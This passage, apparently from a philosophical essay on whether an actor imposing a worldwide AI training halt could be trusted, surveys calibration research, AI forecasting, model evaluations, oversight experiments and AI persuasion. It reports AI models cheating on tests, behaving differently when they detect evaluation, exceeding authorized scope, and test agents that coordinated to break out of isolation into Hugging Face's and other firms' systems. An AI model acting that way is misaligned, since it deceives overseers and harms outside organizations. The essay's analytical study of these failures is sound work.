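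In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programs designed to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more often. About 45 percent of the programs raised weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 percent. Impartial judges who forecast the results couldn't predict which programs would work best.

One likely reason for the difference is that DellaVigna and Pope told their forecasters how people had performed in three basic versions of the same task, so the forecasters had relevant data from which to predict the variations. An actor considering the first worldwide halt has no such data. Getting people to go to the gym is also much simpler than getting governments to use a ten-year pause well, and specialists had long studied exercise.

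AI experts have made errors too, though theirs may help the actor's case. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A laboratory or government that relied on typical expert opinion would then expect to have more time than it has. If the actor had predicted faster progress, it would deserve credit. But the forecasts are about what AI systems can do, and someone can be right about that and wrong about whether the systems will turn against people or whether a halt would help. The questions are also closely related, so a forecaster who gets ten of them right may have been right only about the speed of the underlying trend.

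### What makes people better calibrated

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Some people are very well calibrated. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that when American weather forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of rain, it rained about 30 percent of the time. Forecasters make similar forecasts every day and learn the next day whether they were right.

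Feedback doesn't always help, though. Moore and Healy's participants learned their real scores after every quiz, but they didn't get better at estimating them over eighteen rounds. Eighteen rounds in an afternoon is far less practice than a weather forecaster gets. The quizzes also varied a great deal in difficulty, so participants who learned that one quiz had been easy could infer little about the next. An actor that built up a record through small, voluntary halts would have a similar problem if the final halt were much harder.

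Training improves forecasting a little. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied a four-year tournament in which volunteers forecast world events for a research agency of the American intelligence services. A lesson of less than an hour on reasoning with probabilities improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11 percent. The lesson covered habits that the actor's staff could also learn, such as looking for comparable past cases and averaging several estimates. They could practice on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a particular government will pass a law on data centers. It is unknown whether this would improve their ten-year forecasts, because hardly anyone has collected enough forecasts of that length to check.

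Averaging many people's forecasts often helps more, as DellaVigna and Pope found, and it doesn't require a ten-year wait. But an actor that keeps its plan secret gets little of this benefit, because the few people it can consult will share many of its errors.

An actor that takes a single decisive action doesn't get this feedback. It may never have a second halt in which to apply what it learned from the first, and nobody can score its forecast of what would have happened without the halt. The actor can improve its calibration on other questions first, and it would be reckless not to, but it would then be assuming, without proof, that good calibration carries over to this decision.

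### From the average person to one actor

Most of the experiments on overconfidence used students or people recruited online, who had little at stake. Moore and Healy's participants earned about $20 each. High stakes do not guarantee accuracy, as the Castle Bravo forecast showed, though somebody deciding the fate of the world might take more care than these participants did. Tetlock's experts were professionals answering questions about their own subject, so overprecision is not limited to undergraduates taking trivia quizzes. There is little evidence on whether the effects of power found in the laboratory also occur among government leaders.

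An actor may also be an organization, which could hire people to look for flaws in its plans, make its forecasters record their predictions, and require several committees to agree before it acts. These practices might remove many of the errors individuals make. But if the committees know which answer the leaders want, the practices might also make the leaders more confident without making them more accurate.

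Even for an individual, an average is only a starting point. If most people's 90 percent ranges are too narrow, a laboratory that knows nothing else about the actor should widen the actor's ranges. It should stop if it learns that the actor has made hundreds of forecasts and is well calibrated. So the experiments can't show that a given actor is unfit to decide for others, but they give both the actor and its subjects a reason not to rely on the actor's own judgment of its fitness.

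Everything in these experiments applies to the subjects too, because they are also human. A rival laboratory may reject the order because it overrates its own safety work, and a government may see the actor's ambition clearly but miss its own. On Raz's test, their errors count in the actor's favor. Suppose the actor is 90 percent sure that the laboratory would do better by following the order, and the laboratory is 90 percent sure that it would do better on its own. Only one of them can be right, so together they average 90 percent confidence and 50 percent accuracy. At least one must therefore be badly overconfident, and neither can tell which from how sure it feels.

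## Tests and incidents as evidence about AI systems

The decisive actor's leaders may be overconfident, but they could reply that their AI's judgment matters most. Researchers can examine an AI in ways they can't examine a person. They can give it the same problem a thousand times, change one word and run it again, or look at the numbers inside it while it works. Nobody can rehearse a worldwide halt, but such tests might supply some of the track record that the actor lacks. The simplest test would be to ask the AI how well it will do.

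### Whether AI systems can predict their own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave early grounds for optimism. The larger language models it tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were in a suitable format. Models could also learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly, although these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of question.

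A later study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), tested models on tasks and not just quiz questions. It had them estimate their chance of success on single-step tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, and the more capable Llama and GPT models were no less so than the weaker ones. But most of the models were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. An AI can be good at this and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance of success on tasks that it solves 60 percent of the time, and a 70 percent chance on tasks that it solves 30 percent of the time. Someone could use these estimates to choose between two tasks, but would be misled about whether either was worth attempting.

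Predicting success on tasks with many steps is closer to what the actor would need to do. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of tasks at a computer terminal and predicted their success before taking any action. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the most overconfident, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell, so the errors grew to 15 and 41 points. Moore and Healy's participants overestimated themselves on hard quizzes in much the same way.

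An error of 15 points could easily reverse the decision about the halt. In the earlier example, following the order was better if the probability that the assessment behind it was sound exceeded 0.53. If an AI put that probability at 0.65 and was 15 points too confident, the true figure would be 0.50.

The actor's leaders could subtract 15 points from whatever their AI tells them, but that works only if the error is the same for halts as for terminal tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It found that a model's accuracy varied greatly even between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide. It also warns against trusting an AI simulation of people's behavior just because it predicted the things researchers could check.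 The actor would probably use such a simulation to predict how governments will respond to its order, and could check it only against what governments have already done.

### What an AI's account of itself is worth

The leaders would also want to know how their AI will behave. They might ask whether it would exceed its orders, or whether it would give up control after ten years.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and misusing a tool, and compared the predictions with what the models did. A model's answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted its behavior just as well as its answers about itself. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior at least as well as its own did. Larger models did no better in this respect, and the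 self-descriptions tended to be flattering. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior it was predicting.

If the actor's AI promises to hand back control, a rival laboratory learns roughly as much as it would by asking its own AI whether that AI would hand back control.

There is some evidence that models have access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. In some scenarios, the models detected the insertion and named the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' internal states without changing the visible text, and found that the models' reports depended on the changes. However, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh,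 Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulation of their internal states from manipulation of their input. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual without knowing what. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

Even proven introspection might be of limited use. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept as a minimal example of introspection a model that correctly worked out its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They reject a model's description of how it wrote a poem or story. Asking whether an AI will return power in ten years looks more like the second case, since the AI will by then have spent ten years running the halt, and there may be no present state that settles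 the answer.

### AI forecasters

An AI might know a lot about the world even if it knows little about itself. On September 5, 2026, an AI system became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-center development. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

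Comparisons with the best human forecasters are closer and more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a stake in the reputation of human superforecasters, but the Institute concedes the point and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

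Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than they would have by repeating that price. After correcting for the number of tests, none did better, including the superforecasters. Nobody predicting the result of the first worldwide halt will have a market price to start from.

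In the most direct contest, held in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems did far worse than the top ten, so averaging forecasts helps only if most of them are good.

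These results support the actor's case. If its AI forecasts as well as the best people do, it has better judgment on many questions than most governments and laboratories. But its subjects can use AI forecasts too. One company sells forecasts that take ten minutes and cost a few dollars, and a laboratory that buys one is still judging for itself. AI forecasting therefore favors the actor only to the extent that its forecaster is much better than any that others can get.

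Forecasting contests also use questions unlike those the actor has to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses several kinds of question on which AI forecasters have not yet been shown to perform well. One kind is the conditional question, about what will happen if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts expected gradual improvement.

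A causal question is even harder, because the right answer to a conditional question can suggest the wrong answer to the causal one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. The actor orders a halt 80 percent of the time if the world is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is safe. Without a halt, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent in the dangerous world and 4 percent in the safe one. A halt cuts each figure in half.

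| | Dangerous world | Fairly safe world | Chance of catastrophe that an accurate forecaster would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the actor orders a halt | 30% | 2% | 24% |
| If it doesn't | 60% | 4% | 15% |

The forecaster is right that catastrophe is more likely if a halt occurs, because halts mostly occur when things are already bad. But anyone who treated this forecast as advice would reject an order that halves the risk. A forecaster can correct for this if it knows how dangerous the world already is, but the actor and its critics disagree about that.

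The Institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The results would be useful evidence about whether AI systems understand causal questions at all, but they can't show that the systems know how real governments behave.

The halt also lasts thirty times as long as the four-month Metaculus Cup. And it concerns AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some experts regard this as a single large error that affects many related questions, and others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates fails for AI. In either case, a good record on elections and oil prices would be weak evidence of how well a forecaster judges the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

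### Where tests and conduct came apart in 2026

Another approach is to observe what the AI does rather than rely on what it predicts. The developer puts the system in a realistic situation and records whether it obeys its instructions. These tests are much better evidence than a self-report, but the events of 2026 showed how they can go wrong.

Some systems behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model. A system might misbehave in 10 percent of the cases it takes to be real, never misbehave when it suspects a test, and recognize 95 percent of tests. It would then fail only about one test in 200 and have about a 22 percent chance of passing 299 in a row, the record that seemed enough to put a failure rate below 1 percent.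 The actor can easily run 299 tests on a computer, but it cannot easily design a test that its AI mistakes for the real situation, particularly if that situation is taking control of the world's data centers.

Scores can also depend on how testers treat cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. In June 2026 it found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100 honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 60 percent if cheating counts as failure, 75 percent if testers discard those attempts, and 80 percent if they accept the results. Each method is reasonable, but for someone who wants to hand the system a decisive task, the 20 percent cheating rate may matter more than the success rate, because a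 system that satisfies the test without doing the task might do the same with the halt.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation the next month, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments meant to be sealed and into outside organizations' systems.

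Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and has taken steps to become one, but its point about timing is sound. A decisive actor would probably use its AI before any public release, so tests designed for release might never take place.

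The risk of such incidents also limits how realistic a test can be. If an AI were given access to real networks to test whether it could halt all frontier training, the test might cause an unplanned halt. Isolating the system more tightly would make the test safer, but might also make it easier for the AI to recognize that it is being tested.

Testing did produce a useful result in September. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on a public leaderboard by late November, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The leaderboard ranks models by users' blind votes on their answers, so a high rank is not evidence that a model stays within its authorized scope.

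### Why a failure tells more than a pass

The Astra result is an example of how failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a test catches 40 percent of unfit systems and wrongly fails 2 percent of fit ones. A laboratory that initially thinks the actor's AI is equally likely to be fit or unfit should be 95 percent sure that it is unfit if it fails, but only 62 percent sure that it is fit if it passes.

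Retraining makes a pass even weaker evidence. Suppose the developer adjusts the system after each failure and gives it up to three attempts. If the adjustments don't cure unfit systems and the attempts are independent, about 94 percent of unfit systems will eventually pass. A pass would then raise the laboratory's confidence that the system is fit from 50 to just 52 percent. Developers have good reason to retrain a system with a known fault, since retraining might remove it. But an outsider who sees only the final pass can't tell a cured system from one that has learned what the test looks like. Telling them apart requires the record of failed attempts and new tests that weren't used in the retraining.

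A better test reduces the asymmetry. If a test caught 98 percent of unfit systems, a pass would be nearly as informative as a failure. Testers of ordinary products can learn how many faults they miss from what goes wrong after release. They can't do this for a decisive act that happens once, so the 98 percent figure would be a guess.

A failure doesn't settle Raz's question either, since an AI that sometimes exceeds its instructions may still serve the rival laboratories better than a race among careless developers would. The actor could show its subjects its AI's failure rate and argue that their own is worse. But exceeding instructions is especially dangerous here, because the AI would have just removed the other systems that could help people shut it down.

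### Who does the assessing

So far, developers have supplied most of the evidence about their own systems. When they release a model, they publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran and what they concluded. They choose the tests and decide which results are bad enough to matter. System cards can contain damaging admissions, and outsiders would know much less without them, but readers can't see what the developer left out.

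AI systems sometimes help evaluate themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. If the models overrate Claude's contribution by a constant amount, the trend is still informative, though the level isn't. If newer models rate more generously than older ones, the trend is unreliable too. An actor that cited such an index as proof of its AI's competence would be relying partly on the AI's own assessment.

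In September, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases for the training of its frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. A safety case has an advantage over a list of test scores because a critic can see which claims the conclusion depends on and attack the weakest. But a clear safety case can still have a false premise, and its writers may not know which one it is.

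Outside evaluators could correct for some of this. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, no pay that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the companies. They also asked each company to admit several organizations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.

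By early December, the companies had done part of this. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. That seems hard to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its employees. The team's six members have company computers and office space. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The team doesn't get customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

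OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

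Contact between staff and evaluators has already caused conflict. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees are the people most likely to know about a secret plan, and they will tell evaluators less if they fear for their jobs.

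The White House accord of September 29, a voluntary agreement signed by six technology companies, adds a third form of assessment. It provides for internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The audits had not yet begun on December 3, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review of compliance by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

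### What an outsider could establish about a decisive act

Apollo's work at OpenAI is a fairly good example of what an outsider can hope to learn. Apollo will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests bring out such behavior, whether the models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. If a decisive actor passed all these checks, the rival laboratory would have better evidence than the actor's own assurances, because it would know that competent people had looked for sabotage where it was most likely to leave traces.

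An evaluator with good access could also check whether the actor's published test results match its records, how many versions failed before one passed, and how the AI's past forecasts compare with what happened. It could find out whether anybody at the company understands the plan, and whether some technical limit really would end the AI's control after ten years. An unfavorable finding on any of these might be enough for the laboratory to reject the order to halt.

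But even complete access to the actor's servers wouldn't reveal how governments will use ten years without frontier training, or what the rivals would have done without the order. Evaluators might have well-informed opinions on both, but so might many other people. Expertise in AI testing also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much medical progress is worth giving up for a lower risk of catastrophe. Evaluators could therefore improve the estimate of how the actor's AI will behave, which is one side of Raz's comparison, but the other side and the weights would remain about as uncertain as before.

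Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is encouraging, but bank examiners can observe many banks over many years, including some that fail, and a regulator can act on what they find. The evaluators now at the AI companies are there by invitation. An actor planning to impose its will on everybody would have little reason to invite them to inspect that plan, or could require them to redact it.

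Suppose it did let the evaluators in and they approved. The laboratory couldn't examine the evidence itself, but Raz allows that people may learn of an authority's justification through testimony, so a published verdict might satisfy his knowability condition. The verdict would also have to come early enough for the laboratory to find out who the evaluators were, who had paid them and what they hadn't been allowed to see. If they published the whole plan, rivals would have the warning that Critch feared. If they published only their approval, the laboratory would have to decide whether to trust a judgment it couldn't check.

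## Whether people can recognize a judge better than themselves

People often trust judgments they can't check. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses a modern version of the problem, in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe, but lacks the time or ability to become an expert herself. Goldman thinks she can still sometimes have good reasons to trust one more than the other.

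If subjects could recognize the decisive actor as a better judge in this way, they wouldn't have to work out for themselves whether the world needs a halt. But subjects are novices about different things. A rival laboratory knows a lot about training AI and perhaps little about treaties, and many citizens know little about either. Governments may know better than the actor how they would use ten years without frontier training. The actor could therefore be the best judge of the danger while some of its subjects are better judges of what would happen after the order.

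### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can rarely evaluate an expert's premises, but she may see who does better in an exchange. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first expert probably knows more. Goldman treats quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. An AI can answer almost anything fluently in seconds, so its fluency is very weak evidence that it knows more. But the rival laboratory still learns something if a critic asks how the actor will give up control after ten years and gets no answer, even if the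 laboratory can't judge the rest of the plan.

The agreement of other experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of the halt. The weight of both together is

P(X and Y | good) / P(X and Y | bad) = [P(X | good) / P(X | bad)] × [P(Y | X, good) / P(Y | X, bad)]

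Suppose each expert endorses a good halt 80 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time. One endorsement raises an undecided laboratory's confidence from 50 to 67 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 80. If the second expert simply repeats the first, the second endorsement is equally likely whether the halt is good or bad, so the laboratory should stay at 67 percent. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle that such repetition adds no evidence isn't true in general, and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail if followers are good at choosing whom to follow, since their choice would then be evidence about the expert they chose. But the actor's employees who believe its theory of AI risk would add little to its case unless they had examined the theory critically.

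Credentials show that established experts consider someone competent in the methods of their field. The actor's engineers may have excellent credentials in machine learning, but no field's methods include halting AI worldwide. Outside evaluators could vouch for some of the actor's tests, but not for its plan as a whole.

On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Still, a favorable report from an interested party is weak evidence. The actor would gain enormous power from the halt and its rivals would lose revenue, so their interests give the public no clear reason to prefer either side. An admission against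 the speaker's interest, such as a rival laboratory saying that its own safety work is inadequate, would be strong evidence.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate when a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. People who can't repair a car can still see that it runs again. If the actor predicts that AI systems will pass some test by March, the public can check in March, but it can never check the claim that a catastrophe would have happened without the halt.

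Checkable forecasts, unanswered objections, admissions against interest and the views of independent critics might well show the laboratory that the actor knows more about AI than it does. They help much less in judging the actor's claim that people will do better if they obey it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling experts' disputes themselves, but argues for giving up the problem as he framed it. A laboratory that can't tell whom to believe may have to remain unsure.

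### Experiments with weaker judges

Alignment researchers study how people or weaker AI systems can supervise systems that know more than they do, a similar problem known as "scalable oversight." One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave debaters science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges chose between two answers to a question about the story. With no help, people chose correctly 60 percent of the time and AI judges 48 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, right or wrong, people chose correctly 78 percent of the time and AI judges 54 percent. After a debate, the figures were 88 and 76 percent. People also had a good sense of when they were right. After debates with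 a fixed transcript, the answers in which they were at least 75 percent confident were correct 94 percent of the time.

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated highest. The AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. An actor that uses its AI to argue for its own order is like the lone adviser.

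The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the story, and they could present quotations that a program had verified. Khan and colleagues expect that without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. A decisive AI might also reason better than its judges, and that advantage would be harder to offset than access to a text the judges can't see.

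In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had AI systems play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points when trusted systems check slightly stronger ones in the best number of steps.

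| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% (a judge who guesses gets 50%) |
| Mafia, in which players must find a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw that an AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| A war game in which an AI tries to escape its company | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap widened. These are extrapolations from simple games, in which the researchers told the models to deceive. More capable judges did better in the debates, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, which is encouraging but helps people only if the judges keep improving too.

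*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why debate sometimes fails. In the study, one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second criticized it, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just noting them. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, judges checked far less once it had spoken. The explanation is tentative because the study tested only five combinations.

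The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3 percentage points but made two stronger judges slightly worse. A subject would have to know how weak a judge it was to choose the better format.

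Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a situation closer to that of the public. Their 507 human judges weren't experts, the topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single AI adviser didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Groups that took a weighted vote did best, and their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

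Even that best result leaves a third of the answers wrong when there are only two to choose from. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, wasn't statistically significant. AI judges did not benefit consistently, so a laboratory couldn't safely rely on a weaker AI to judge. But debate did help people, so a public that heard a strong case against the halt would be in a better position than one that heard only from the actor.

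### Questions without an answer key

Researchers could measure all these effects because they knew the answers. The story settled what its characters had done, and a program could test the code. Khan and colleagues needed those answers to discover that persuasive lone advisers mislead people, and Elasky and colleagues needed them to show that a critic was better than the judge. Neither study shows whether its results carry over to subjects where no program can verify the answer.

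Nobody has a list of the correct weights of people's reasons, so the actor's AI can't be tested against one. In the invented example of the rival laboratory, the actor passed Raz's test when preventing a catastrophe had a weight of 20 and failed when it had a weight of 15. Two debaters could agree on every probability in that example while one argued for a weight of 20 and the other for 15, and neither would have a verified quotation to show the judge.

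*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies conversations in which a person checks an AI's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these figures are 20 and 10 percent, at most 30 percent of false claims get past one check, and at most about 0.2 percent get past five independent checks. If no check can tell a false claim from a true one, all false claims get through, however many checks the person runs. Claims about how much medical progress is worth seem close to this case.

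The laboratory could use debates and forecasts to improve its estimates of the danger, and then apply its own view of what matters. This would be sensible, but the laboratory would be using the actor as an adviser and still relying on its own judgment about how to weigh its reasons. To recognize the actor as an authority on the whole question, the laboratory would need grounds for thinking that the actor weighs those reasons better than the laboratory does.

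People sometimes recognize good judgment about values. A woman may trust a friend's advice about a family quarrel because, over the years, the friend has noticed things she missed and she has later come to agree. The laboratory could similarly give the actor's AI hundreds of moral problems and see whether its answers still looked right after some thought. This could expose an AI with terrible values. However, later agreement is a good sign only if it comes from seeing the matter more clearly. If the AI explained its answers, the laboratory might instead agree because the AI is persuasive.

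### How far AI can persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

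The AI systems changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

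The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims on average. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', the average fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

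Suppose a weak persuader convinces the laboratory 50 percent of the time if the actor meets the normal justification thesis, and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. A laboratory that started at 50 percent confidence and ends up convinced should be about 83 percent confident. If a much better persuader succeeds 90 percent of the time when the actor meets the thesis and 80 percent when it doesn't, the laboratory should be only about 53 percent confident. It will feel far more certain than that, because feeling certain is part of being convinced. The same applies to a population that supports the halt after the actor's AI has talked to everyone. On the version of Raz's requirement that includes actual belief, persuasion could produce the belief but wouldn't justify it.

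The experiments don't show that AI can convince anyone of anything. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers about policies, with little at stake. The directors of a laboratory would have their own experts and would be much more suspicious. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up with a median delay of ten months. But an actor that needs the laboratory to stop training on a particular day only needs the effect to last until then.

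Khan and colleagues' comparison suggests that being convinced should be better evidence when an opponent argues back. But if the actor is far ahead of everybody else, there may be no independent AI strong enough to argue against its AI. The actor could assign a copy of its own AI to argue against the halt, as researchers often use the same model for both sides of a debate. The laboratory would then have to trust that the copy was really trying to win, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. If the actor was willing to wait, the laboratory could also reduce the AI's advantage by insisting on short messages and plenty of time to check them.

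### Why people trust doctors and engineers

A defender of the actor could reply that this standard is too strict. Most patients can't check a diagnosis and most passengers can't inspect an aircraft, but they rely on the doctor and the engineers, and would be foolish not to.

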